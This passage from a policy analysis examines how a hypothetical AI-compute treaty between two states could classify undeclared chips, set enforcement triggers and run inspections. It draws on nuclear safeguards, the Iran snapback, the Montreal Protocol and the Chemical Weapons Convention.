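| 90 days | 130 chips | 1,300 chips | 13,000 chips |
| 180 days | 64 chips | 640 chips | 6,400 chips |
| Two years | 16 chips | 160 chips | 1,600 chips |

These estimates, like the IAEA's, are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that A already has the code, data and staff for the run and that its chips never fail. If A could train only in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about 2,600 chips instead of 1,300.

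The assumption that B needs only 90 days is much less cautious, because a state that hides a warehouse will leave it off the next register too. An informant might tell B about the warehouse within a month, or B might take two years to find it, in which case 160 chips would be enough for the run. Requiring a register every 30 days would raise the threshold to 3,900 chips only if B could also detect an omission and act on it within 30 days.

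B would struggle to find 1,300 chips from the outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so 1,300 would draw about 1.5, and satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten call the FLOP threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. If B needs 90 days, the breaking point for satellites is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount 10,000 H100s could perform in that time. Satellites could therefore help B find a significant omission if the treaty covered only runs of 10^26 FLOP, but probably not if the threshold were 10^25.

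The line also determines how much B must inspect at A's declared sites. Suppose A's register lists a million chips in 31,250 racks, but A has secretly moved a significant quantity of them and left dummy racks behind. B wants a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, which the 2001 glossary calls high. Under the sampling formula from nuclear safeguards, B would have to inspect about 1,750 racks. If the treaty covered only runs of 10^26 FLOP, B could inspect about 180. At 10^24, it would have to inspect about 13,700, because only four racks would be dummies.

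### Percentages and fixed numbers

A tolerance of 1% would excuse 10,000 missing chips in A's register. They could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than 12 days, and seven such runs in a quarter. In a state with 20,000 chips, the same tolerance would excuse 200, which would need about 19 months for one run. The number of excused chips would also grow whenever a state bought more. These figures support what Scher and colleagues argue, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their share of the total.

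The main argument for a percentage is that honest errors grow with inventory size, so a fixed line is harder for a large state to meet. Gaps in present knowledge suggest how hard it could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a particular company, which is more than 800 times the line. A's first registers could likewise contain several honest omissions of more than 1,300 chips. That is a good reason to give A time to complete them, but chips omitted by mistake are just as capable of finishing a run.

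A percentage is more useful as a sign of poor record-keeping. If a state with 2,000 chips left out 500, those 500 would need almost eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP, but B would have little reason to trust the rest of the register. According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors may similarly treat the sudden removal of less than a significant quantity as an abrupt diversion if it is a large part of the declared stock.

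Any tolerance should apply to a state's total number of chips across all sites. If A could omit 40 chips at each of 50 sites, it could hide 2,000, and those chips could work together without being in one building. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across sites of 16 chips connected by 100-megabit internet links. Over two years, 34 such sites, with about $31 million of hardware, could match a 10^25 FLOP run in a single cluster, although they would waste nearly two-thirds of their computation. Matching a 10^26 FLOP run took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. These figures are extrapolated from smaller published experiments.

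A would not have to register any of those 34 sites individually, so A and B should copy Scher and colleagues' rule that chips working together count as one cluster. Rahman would also require registration of clusters above a memory threshold, because memory limits the size of model a small site can train.

### How the line moves

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed threefold each year, the 1,300-chip line would fall to about 430 chips after one year and 140 after two. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would by itself lower the line from 1,300 chips to about 180. The parties would also have to lower the treaty's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because otherwise A could lawfully train a much more capable model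 without telling B.

Newer chips matter less for the calculation because the parties count in H100-equivalents. If a new chip were twice as fast as an H100, 650 of them would reach the threshold. However, they would be harder to find because they would use less power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after two years the chips needed for the same run would draw only about 0.6 megawatts.

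The parties therefore need a quick way to change the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If A and B used this rule, a reduction that A opposed would last only 30 days. It would probably be safer to reduce the threshold automatically every year unless both parties agreed to keep it unchanged.

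### What a chip count leaves out

A count on a single day doesn't show how long the chips have been missing. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, which could be 1,300 chips for 90 days or 650 for 180. B should therefore add up chip-days across sites and registers. The IAEA uses a similar concept for nuclear material called *protracted diversion*, in which a state removes small amounts that together reach a significant quantity.

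Intent matters because A is more likely to misuse chips it has deliberately hidden. Since motives are hard to prove, the rule should refer to acts of concealment, such as forged delivery papers or dummy racks.

The classification should also reward a party for reporting its own omissions. Suppose an official in A discovers that 1,500 chips are missing from the register. If reporting them would bring the same response as being caught, the official has a strong reason to keep quiet. The reward should go only to a party that reports before the other side asks. Inspectors should also be able to check what the chips have done, because reporting them would not undo a run they had already completed.

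Some omissions can't be measured as a quantity. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies include missing material, but also denying inspectors access and tampering with their equipment. If A withholds a test result, B can judge the omission by what A was able to do while B did not know the result.

### A three-level classification

The classification below is an illustration and does not come from any agreement. It uses fixed numbers, although the IAEA has moved towards judgement. The IAEA's 2001 glossary treated any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly, whereas the 2022 edition refers to "a significant inventory difference". The IAEA has a permanent staff and a Board to judge what is significant, but A and B may have no judge they both trust, so fixed numbers would probably suit them better.

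| Level | Undeclared chips | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable error | Fewer than 130 | A late, wrong or vague entry that the party corrects when asked |
| Serious failure | 130 to 1,299 | Any concealment; the same kind of error in three successive registers; failure to correct an error in time; late reporting of a dangerous test result |
| Significant omission | 1,300 or more, or 116,000 chip-days | Withheld information that let the party complete a forbidden activity before the other could respond |

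A party that reported its own omission first would move down one level, unless the chips had already completed a forbidden run.

The lower line is a tenth of the upper one, so A would have to make ten errors of that size at once for them to add up to a significant omission. A group of 130 chips would need almost two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP. B could ignore the smallest differences, which would avoid some false alarms. The IAEA leaves unmatched shipments of less than about 0.002 significant quantities out of its routine statements to states, and the same fraction here would be about three chips.

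**Forty chips missing through a clerical error.** This is a correctable error, because 40 chips would need almost eight years to finish the run. B should still ask to see the chips and the purchase records, since A would also blame a clerk if it were hiding the chips. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, both thresholds would be ten times lower and the same mistake would be a serious failure.

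**1,500 chips in one hidden site** could finish the run in 77 days, so leaving them out is a significant omission even if A says that it used them to forecast the weather. A might object that its software kept the chips working at only 40% of their peak, and that they would therefore have needed 96 days, slightly more than the 90 that B allows itself. To avoid this argument, the treaty should set the threshold as a number of chips and leave the formula to an explanatory note.

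**100 chips are missing from each of six successive registers.** The first omission is a correctable error, and the third makes it a serious failure. After that, the level depends on whether the same chips are missing each time, which serial numbers could establish. The same 100 chips would have accumulated 45,000 chip-days between the first register and the sixth, well short of what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. If A instead left out a new hundred each time and kept the earlier ones hidden, it would have accumulated 135,000 chip-days by the sixth register. Its 600 undeclared chips would be less than half the line, but they could already have finished the run. This would be a significant omission, although scattered chips would have produced a worse model than a single cluster.

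Suppose A reports a dangerous-capability result 60 days late. The IAEA sets its shortest deadlines for the material closest to use in a bomb. A trained model that has shown a dangerous ability is closer to use than a warehouse of chips, because A could copy or release it within hours, so A should have to report the result within a few days. A 60-day delay is a serious failure even if A kept the model locked away and spent the time repeating the test, since A could have sent a provisional report. The delay would become a significant omission if the treaty required safeguards before release and A released the model without them during those 60 days.

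**A complete register with vague descriptions of use.** The invented treaty requires A to list only the location, type and number of its chips, so a vague description of their use breaches no duty. Suppose the parties add a duty to describe use, and A enters "scientific research" for a site with 100,000 chips. No chips are missing and B's inspectors know where to go, so the entry is a correctable error while A still has time to supply a list of jobs. If A does not supply the list, the entry becomes a serious failure, because those chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. It should not become a significant omission without evidence of an unreported run, because a vague entry is less serious than hiding a warehouse of chips.

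## Single-event and graduated triggers

When B first finds evidence of an omission, it usually won't know how many chips are missing, so it can't yet tell how serious the omission is. The treaty still has to specify what B may do right away. Under a *single-event trigger*, one specified failure sets off the full response, such as ending the treaty. Under a *graduated trigger*, the response grows as the failure becomes more serious, is repeated or continues.

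### The case for each design

The main advantage of a single-event trigger is clarity. If the treaty ends whenever inspectors find 1,300 undeclared chips, both governments know the rule in advance, and A cannot persuade B to delay for another round of consultations. The response is also quick, which matters most when breakout time is short. With 5,000 hidden H100s, A would need only 23 days to complete a forbidden training run, and it could use up that time by disputing whether B's protest was proportionate.

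But A may not believe the threat, because ending the treaty hurts B too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which states would punish a violator partly by no longer complying themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger. A could reasonably doubt that B would return to an unrestricted race over 0.13% of A's chips. Extra inspections would hurt B much less, so A has more reason to expect them.

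A graduated trigger also allows for honest mistakes and keeps both parties in the agreement, so B's inspectors keep their access to A's sites. But A can learn the penalty at each step and keep its violations small enough to incur only the lowest. B may never find a single omission serious enough to dispute, even as the number of hidden chips grows. Each extra step also gives the parties another chance to bargain.

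### How often would an honest agreement end?

Suppose both states comply, and B's quarterly check of A has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If one alarm ends the treaty, the chance that it ends within n quarters is

1 − 0.98^n

Over five years, or 20 quarters, that is about 33%. If A checks B in the same way, it rises to 55%.

The 2% has to cover all of A's territory. In the earlier power-meter example, the most lenient threshold had roughly that error rate at a single site. With 50 such sites, a single-event trigger would have about a 98% chance of ending the treaty in its first year even if A complied.

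B could instead require two independent signals in the same quarter, such as a power reading and a gap in the supply records. If each has a 2% false-alarm rate, the probability that both go off by mistake is 0.04% a quarter, or 0.8% over five years. However, B would respond more slowly to real cheating. If each signal detects a real violation 60% of the time, detection takes an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, quarters with one signal and 1/0.36, or about 2.8, quarters when both must go off in the same quarter.

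B could instead count the two signals even if they came in different quarters, or wait for three alarms from a single signal.

| What ends the treaty | Chance of ending an honest treaty in five years | Average time to catch a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 33% | 1.7 quarters |
| Both signals, in any quarters | 11% | 2.1 quarters |
| Both signals, in the same quarter | 0.8% | 2.8 quarters |
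| Three alarms from one signal | 0.7% | 5 quarters |

Waiting for three alarms is a common graduated rule, but here it protects an honest A hardly any better than acting on two signals in one quarter, and it takes nearly twice as long to catch a dishonest A.

Waiting is more dangerous than the averages suggest, because 1,300 hidden chips could finish their run within one quarter. B has a 40% chance of missing the violation in the first quarter if it needs one signal, and a 64% chance if it needs two.

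These figures assume that the two signals err independently. Suppose instead that both rely on the same customs database, and the second signal repeats half of the first's false alarms. If every party complies, the chance that false alarms end the treaty within five years is then 18% instead of 0.8%. Even if the second signal repeated only one in ten of the first's false alarms, the chance would be about 4%.

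The calculation also treats quarters as independent, which is doubtful when A is cheating on purpose. If A has learned to fool B's power meters, it will probably fool them next quarter too. Under a rule that needs both signals, A has to defeat only one of them, so B could wait indefinitely for both to appear.

### Cooperation under imperfect monitoring

Economists have studied much the same problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price, not each other's output. A low price might mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce more for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

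In the model no firm cheats, so every price war starts with a fall in demand. The firms have to fight it anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. B might similarly have to respond to an alarm even if it believed A was honest. But the punishment in the model is temporary, so the theory doesn't imply that an alarm should end the treaty.

Later work gives some support to severe responses. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that the best symmetric arrangements in this model can use just two levels of output, one for cooperation and one for punishment. Pearce explained why in 1992, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Firms that punish more prices, but each more mildly, generally lose efficiency because the additional prices are weaker evidence of cheating.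 This is an argument for B to save its heavy measures for strong evidence.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Let G be what A gains from one quarter of cheating, L what A loses each quarter once cooperation has ended, and δ the weight A gives to the next quarter compared with this one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) works out the case in which sellers detect cheating with probability ρ, punish it forever and never raise a false alarm. Adding a false-alarm rate α to that argument, A will keep the agreement if

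G ≤ δ(ρ − α)L / (1 − δ(1 − α))

With δ = 0.95 and a 60% chance of detection, a single-event trigger without false alarms would deter A from cheating for any gain up to 11.4 times L. A 2% false-alarm rate lowers that limit to 8.0 times L, because A has less to lose by cheating when a false alarm may soon end the agreement anyway. Requiring two signals lowers it to 6.8 times L but makes the agreement worth 37% more to an honest A. That looks like a good trade unless the gain from cheating is very large.

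The temptation could well be that large if a single success wins the race. The formula assumes that B can still punish A afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead models two governments that each choose whether to pause or secretly advance, and a government that breaks out can no longer be punished. Suppose A values a successful breakout at 10, continued cooperation at 6 and an open race at 2, and that an open race follows if B discovers the attempt in time. A will then cheat unless B's chance of discovering it in time is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 50%. If B has only one quarter, acting on a single signal with a 60% detection rate is enough to deter A, but waiting for two such signals is not, because the chance of getting both is only 36%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why short breakout times favour acting on the first alarm.

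Experiments suggest tolerating a first failure. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated game in which the move a player chose was sometimes not the one carried out. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful players did not retaliate for a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, reports that another team successfully repeated the study in 2016. However, no player in the experiment could win outright with one well-timed defection, so the finding applies better to registers filed late than to hidden training runs.

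The number of parties also matters. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that collusion can become impossible in a large cartel whose members see only the market price, because one firm's cheating hardly changes the price. A coalition of forty states would face the same problem if it monitored only worldwide chip sales. B avoids this problem by inspecting A directly.

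### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. Its negotiators worried that if Iran cheated, a permanent member of the Security Council would veto new sanctions, as Just Security explains. They therefore added a "snapback" that no member could block:

1. A participant could take a complaint to the deal's Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it.
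2. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both could then have another 15 days, and the Commission had five more to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
4. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
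5. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The fourth step reverses the veto's usual effect. Sievers and Daws (2020), in an online update to their book on Security Council procedure, note that a permanent member would normally use its veto to stop new sanctions. Here the vote was on keeping the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. The complaining state decided for itself whether Iran's non-performance was significant, so no neutral body had to confirm the violation first.

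The whole procedure could take 65 days, according to the time limits in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). That is reasonable for centrifuges, but about 1,800 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in that time.

France, Germany and Britain began the first stage in January 2020, mainly to save the JCPOA, and the participants soon extended the deadline indefinitely. The United States tried to start the second stage that August. It had left the deal in 2018, but it argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the Security Council's resolution named it as a participant and that leaving could not change this. Most Council members disagreed.

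On 28 August 2025 the E3 notified the Council, two months after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. They cited a stock of more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to postpone the snapback if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Security Council Report says they wanted to finish the snapback before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

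The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got only four votes. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the date as 28 September.

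Russia, China and Iran deny that the snapback took effect. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their three main arguments. They claim that the E3 acted in bad faith by going ahead after Iran had signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA. They also claim that the E3 skipped the first stage, because the Joint Commission never met on the 2020 complaint. And they argue that states that had broken the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits could not use its remedies.

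The argument about the first stage seems the strongest. The E3 had earlier used it when they rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance. They now reply that they did activate the first stage in 2020, and Britain told the Council that the resolution requires only a notification. RUSI's *Snapback* considers the E3 fully within their rights. The third argument is weaker in law, because the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept it, but it is the easiest for other governments to sympathise with.

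The dispute has damaged enforcement. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block any of its actions, and by September 2026 it still had no chair. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a new mandate for the experts who would track violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran told the Secretary-General in a letter dated 2 December that he no longer had a mandate even to report on resolution 2231.

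The snapback suggests that A and B would probably benefit from automatic deadlines. The parties stretched a 15-day consultation stage into more than five years, but the automatic stage ran exactly to its deadline. However, the automatic stage changed only the legal position, and the sanctions still needed cooperation from states that rejected them. A and B should therefore choose a first response that inspectors can confirm at the site, without a committee.

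### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handles suspected non-compliance in stages. A party that doubts another's compliance sends its concerns, with supporting information, to the Protocol's secretariat. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), the secretariat has two weeks to forward them to the accused party, which normally has three months to reply. A party can also report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties considers the case and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides.

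UNEP's *Annex V* lists three kinds of response: help, including money, technology and assistance with collecting and reporting data; a caution; and the suspension of specific rights under the Protocol, for example in trade or funding. A party that fails to report is therefore likely to get help with its figures before it gets a caution.

A typical case from 2025 shows how gentle this can be. Israel reported consuming 4.33 tonnes of one group of chemicals in 2024, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.6. UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations* records that the committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance. Under a single-event trigger, Israel would have had a strong reason not to report the excess.

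The procedure can also be firmer. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the other parties tied its international funding to regular reports and restricted its exports. Russia stopped production in 2000. Victor (1996) judged in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure* that, after about six years, the procedure had contributed significantly to the Protocol's success.

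It works less well against concealment. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. Researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The evidence came from atmospheric measurements, not from any party's declaration, and B could not count on similar evidence.

The Protocol could also give violators time to comply, because a year of excess chemicals does a little more damage to the ozone layer but doesn't give the violator a permanent lead. Most violators lacked money or administrative capacity and were not trying to beat a rival. The Montreal steps would suit A's late or mistaken registers, but would give A far too much time if it had hidden a training cluster.

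### A standstill first, heavier measures later

A combined design would stop the disputed activity at the first serious signal and leave everything else until somebody had established the facts. It could work like this:

1. B gives the treaty's technical body evidence of a kind that the treaty lists in advance, such as supply records showing that at least 1,300 chips never reached their registered site.
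2. Within 24 hours A stops the disputed activity. It switches off the chips in question or slows their connections, and leaves the hardware, logs and saved copies of any model where they are. Inspectors confirm this.
3. A answers the evidence within five days.
4. The standstill lapses after 14 days unless an inspection or a second, independent signal supports the first.
5. Heavier measures, including suspension of the treaty, require a formal finding.

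The five-day deadline comes from Scher and colleagues, who halved the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such replies. Their draft lets its Executive Council order restrictions after it finds a violation. They want the Council to rule within hours or days, so that other parties will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. The standstill would impose a narrow restriction before the ruling, so it would depend less on the Council's speed.

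It would also start and end without a vote, so A could not veto the start and B could not veto the end. The snapback ruled out a veto only at the start, since a state that had brought the sanctions back could veto any later attempt to lift them.

False alarms become much less harmful. At 2% a quarter, an honest A would expect 0.4 standstills in five years, or less than six days with one cluster switched off. If the rate applied separately to each of 50 sites, A would expect 20 standstills, which would take up 280 of about 91,000 site-days, or 0.3%. That is a nuisance, but much better than a 98% chance of losing the treaty in a year.

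The standstill saves B the additional quarter or so that it would otherwise spend waiting for confirmation while the chips kept running. It doesn't make the first signal arrive sooner. B would still wait 1.7 quarters for that signal on average, and A might have finished its run by then.

### Could B use the standstill to stall A?

B's most obvious abuse would be to present weak evidence a week before A's largest training run was due to finish. Making B pay for unfounded standstills would help only a little. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 H100s for 14 days costs $67 million, and B might be willing to pay that to delay its main rival by two weeks.

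A better safeguard would be to make B switch off a cluster of the same size for as long as A's is off, so that B gains no time on A. The technical body should choose the cluster, because B would otherwise offer one it was about to repair. The treaty could also limit each party to, for example, two unsupported standstills a year.

B might also hold back genuine evidence until it could do the most damage. The treaty could require a party to present evidence within a few days of obtaining it, but usually only B's intelligence agency would know when B had obtained it. The matching standstill reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

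A third state that wanted to slow both parties could also forge shipping records, and under a matching rule one forgery would stop two clusters. The technical body should at least check that a document is authentic before the 24 hours begin, even though this gives A a little more time.

A could abuse the rule too. A learns from the standstill that B suspects something, and could use the 24 hours to delete logs. The treaty should treat any deletion after notice as concealment, a serious failure under the classification suggested earlier. A might also let a series of small standstills lapse while its violations accumulated. To prevent this, unexplained signals should stay on the record, and three from the same source within five years could justify a full investigation. An honest A would reach three by accident only 0.7% of the time.

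Some clusters do work that A can't easily interrupt, such as running a model that hospitals use. A should slow these clusters' connections instead of switching off their chips.

The design works badly for a hidden site, because A can deny that the warehouse exists and still readily promise to keep it switched off. B could instead ask for a standstill on A's largest declared runs, but this would punish A heavily if it were innocent and leave its hidden chips running if it were guilty. The first automatic step for an undeclared site should be access to the address.

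## Investigating a suspected breach and dealing with refusal

Suppose B's supply records show that 5,000 H100s never reached a registered site, and an informant gives B the address of a warehouse in A. B needs a lawful way to get inspectors inside, and no AI agreement in force seems to provide one. The closest models are the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bases its inspection rules on the CWC.

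### From a question to a finding

B would normally start by asking A for an explanation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that receives such a question must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the party that asked can request that the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, obtain a better one. If the Council has not resolved the matter after 60 days, that party can request a special session of all the parties. About 1,900 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in those 60 days.

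B can act sooner. The convention advises parties to seek clarification first, but any party may request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of any declared or undeclared site in another party's territory.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any party with a doubt can ask, and nobody can block the question. The answer is due in 10 days | Any party with a concern can ask, and nobody can block the question. The answer is due in 5 days |
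| Records | The Council can have experts examine the available data | The Council can have the technical body compile documents |
| Inspection | Any party can request one but must give its evidence. Three-quarters of the Council can stop it | Any party can request one, on "credible information". Any Council member can block it |
| Report | Inspectors report the facts and how far the state cooperated | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty |
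| Decision | Two-thirds of the Council; no stated standard of proof | The Council, presumably by consensus; no stated standard of proof |

Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, finds the CWC vague even about who decides whether a state has complied. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The inspectors' job is to establish the facts and relate them to the suspicion, without prejudging the outcome.

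Investigators in the Syrian case used a weaker standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2020 a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. HSToday reports that the Council then voted for a decision treating the attacks as proof that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons. The Council did not need to find the hidden stock first. B could make a similar argument if A released a model that seemed to need more computing power than its declared chips could provide, but B would have to rule out that A had found a more efficient training method.

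### Who can stop an inspection

Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If A and B are those two states, A can veto an inspection of its own warehouse. Scher and colleagues wanted the Council to reflect who leads in AI and to limit how many governments must agree. Their rule could work well against a third country, but either member could also use its veto to protect an ally.

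Under the CWC, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead by default. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but the threshold is still three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so B needs only nine of them to support the inspection or stay silent. According to an explanation Trapp cites, the Council decides by vote because suspected violations need prompt decisions, which would be easy to block under a consensus rule.

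*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the MIRI draft. It had a Council of 15 members that approved inspections by simple majority. The suspected state could not have blocked an inspection alone, but the state requesting it would have needed eight votes in favour. An undecided member would therefore in effect have helped the suspected state, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) an undecided member helps the requesting state.

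A consensus rule also makes it harder to hold A responsible. If A vetoes the inspection, it is using a right under the treaty, so it doesn't breach its duty to grant access. A sits on the Council that examines B's evidence, and could empty the warehouse while the Council debates. The draft lets officials search vehicles leaving the site, but only during the 24 hours between the Council's call for an inspection and the deadline for access. It would be better to start those searches when B files its request.

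Even if A vetoes a visit to the warehouse, Article XII of the draft lets a party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take protective action, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews such action but does not have to approve it first, so A could not veto it. It seems wrong that A could block a visit but not an attack.

If the Council approves an inspection, the 24-hour deadline is much stricter than the CWC's. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and its annex then gives the inspected state up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Under the CWC's timetable, A would have five days to delete logs.

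The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. This limit protects A from harassment, but it also prevents B from checking every suspicious electricity load. Inspecting just the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified would take nearly seven years.

### Why nobody has used the chemical procedure

No state seems to have requested a challenge inspection since the CWC took effect. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the idea "uncharted territory", and no request seems to have been reported since.

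This is partly because governments have had easier options. Trapp reports that the OPCW has handled many shortcomings through informal clarification, technical help and targets set by the Council. If someone may have used chemical weapons, the OPCW's Director-General can start an investigation without any government having to make a formal accusation. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that a team can deploy in under 24 hours.

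The incentives probably discourage requests too. B would have to submit its evidence, which might expose an informant. If A had already moved the weapons, B would get a clean report that A could quote for years. The Council would then consider whether B had abused its right and should pay some of the cost. A could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of B. After nearly 30 years without a request, the first one would look very hostile. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, but it is hard to tell how many.

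A and B could avoid much of this by making inspections routine. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. The two sides had carried out 328 by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). But those inspections covered only sites subject to the treaty, so A and B would need to extend the practice to undeclared sites.

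### How a refusal changes the odds

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 2% chance that A is hiding chips. B then finds a discrepancy that appears in 90% of cases where a state is hiding chips and 10% of cases where it isn't. B asks for an inspection, and A refuses. Suppose also that states hiding chips refuse 50% of the time and honest states refuse 5% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 such cases. Its last row also assumes that inspectors find hidden chips 80% of the time.

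| What B has seen | Cases of concealment | Honest cases | Chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| A discrepancy | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| A discrepancy, then a refusal | 9 | 4.9 | 65% |
| A discrepancy, then consent to an inspection | 9 | 93.1 | 9% |
| A discrepancy, then an inspection that finds nothing | 1.8 | 93.1 | 2% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. B starts with odds of 2 to 98, multiplies by 9 for the discrepancy and by 10 for the refusal, and gets about 1.84 to 1, or a probability of 65%.

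After the refusal, concealment is more likely than not, but there is about a one in three chance that A is honest. That might justify further investigation, but it is weak support for ending a treaty. Without the discrepancy, the refusal would be much weaker evidence. If B had picked the warehouse at random and A had refused, the chance of concealment would be only 17%.

The factor of ten is the most doubtful number. If the warehouse belonged to A's air force, an honest A might refuse half as often as a dishonest one, and the chance of concealment would rise only from 16% to 27%. The calculation also assumes that the discrepancy and the refusal are independent once B knows whether A is honest. But a badly run ministry might lose track of chips and then refuse an inspection to avoid embarrassment. B would then be counting the same incompetence as two separate pieces of evidence for concealment.

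### Secrets and managed access

A can have good reasons to keep inspectors out even when it is complying with the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even those not used for AI. A laboratory may fear that inspectors will see an unreleased model or copy its code. A may also suspect that B chose the site to spy on it.

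Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, *managed access* lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets while inspectors establish the facts they came for. The state can propose an alternative to full access, but must then make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to demonstrate compliance. The convention's annex lets the state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Because many of the sites are private, governments also need domestic rules for these visits. Australia's implementing law included a section on managed access (Australian Government, 1994).

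Logging off the computers would not work well for A and B, because the inspectors would be there to check the computers. They would need to learn how many chips the warehouse holds and whether those chips could do a large training run, without seeing the work itself. They could start with the power supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so a building that can draw only 1 megawatt could run no more than about 830. Inspectors could check the cables and look for generators without entering the server room. They would also need to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt.

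If the supply were large enough for 5,000 H100s, A could let the inspectors count covered racks and check the speed of the connections between them. A would have to submit some of the work for re-running at a secure facility only if these checks did not settle the question.

Scher and colleagues' draft already lets sensitive declared sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access, though they worry that other parties may find this unfair. If A and B are the United States and China, the draft's rule on unfiltered sharing would also have to change, because A has little reason to trust managed access if B sees everything the inspectors report.

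### Russia's refusal under New START

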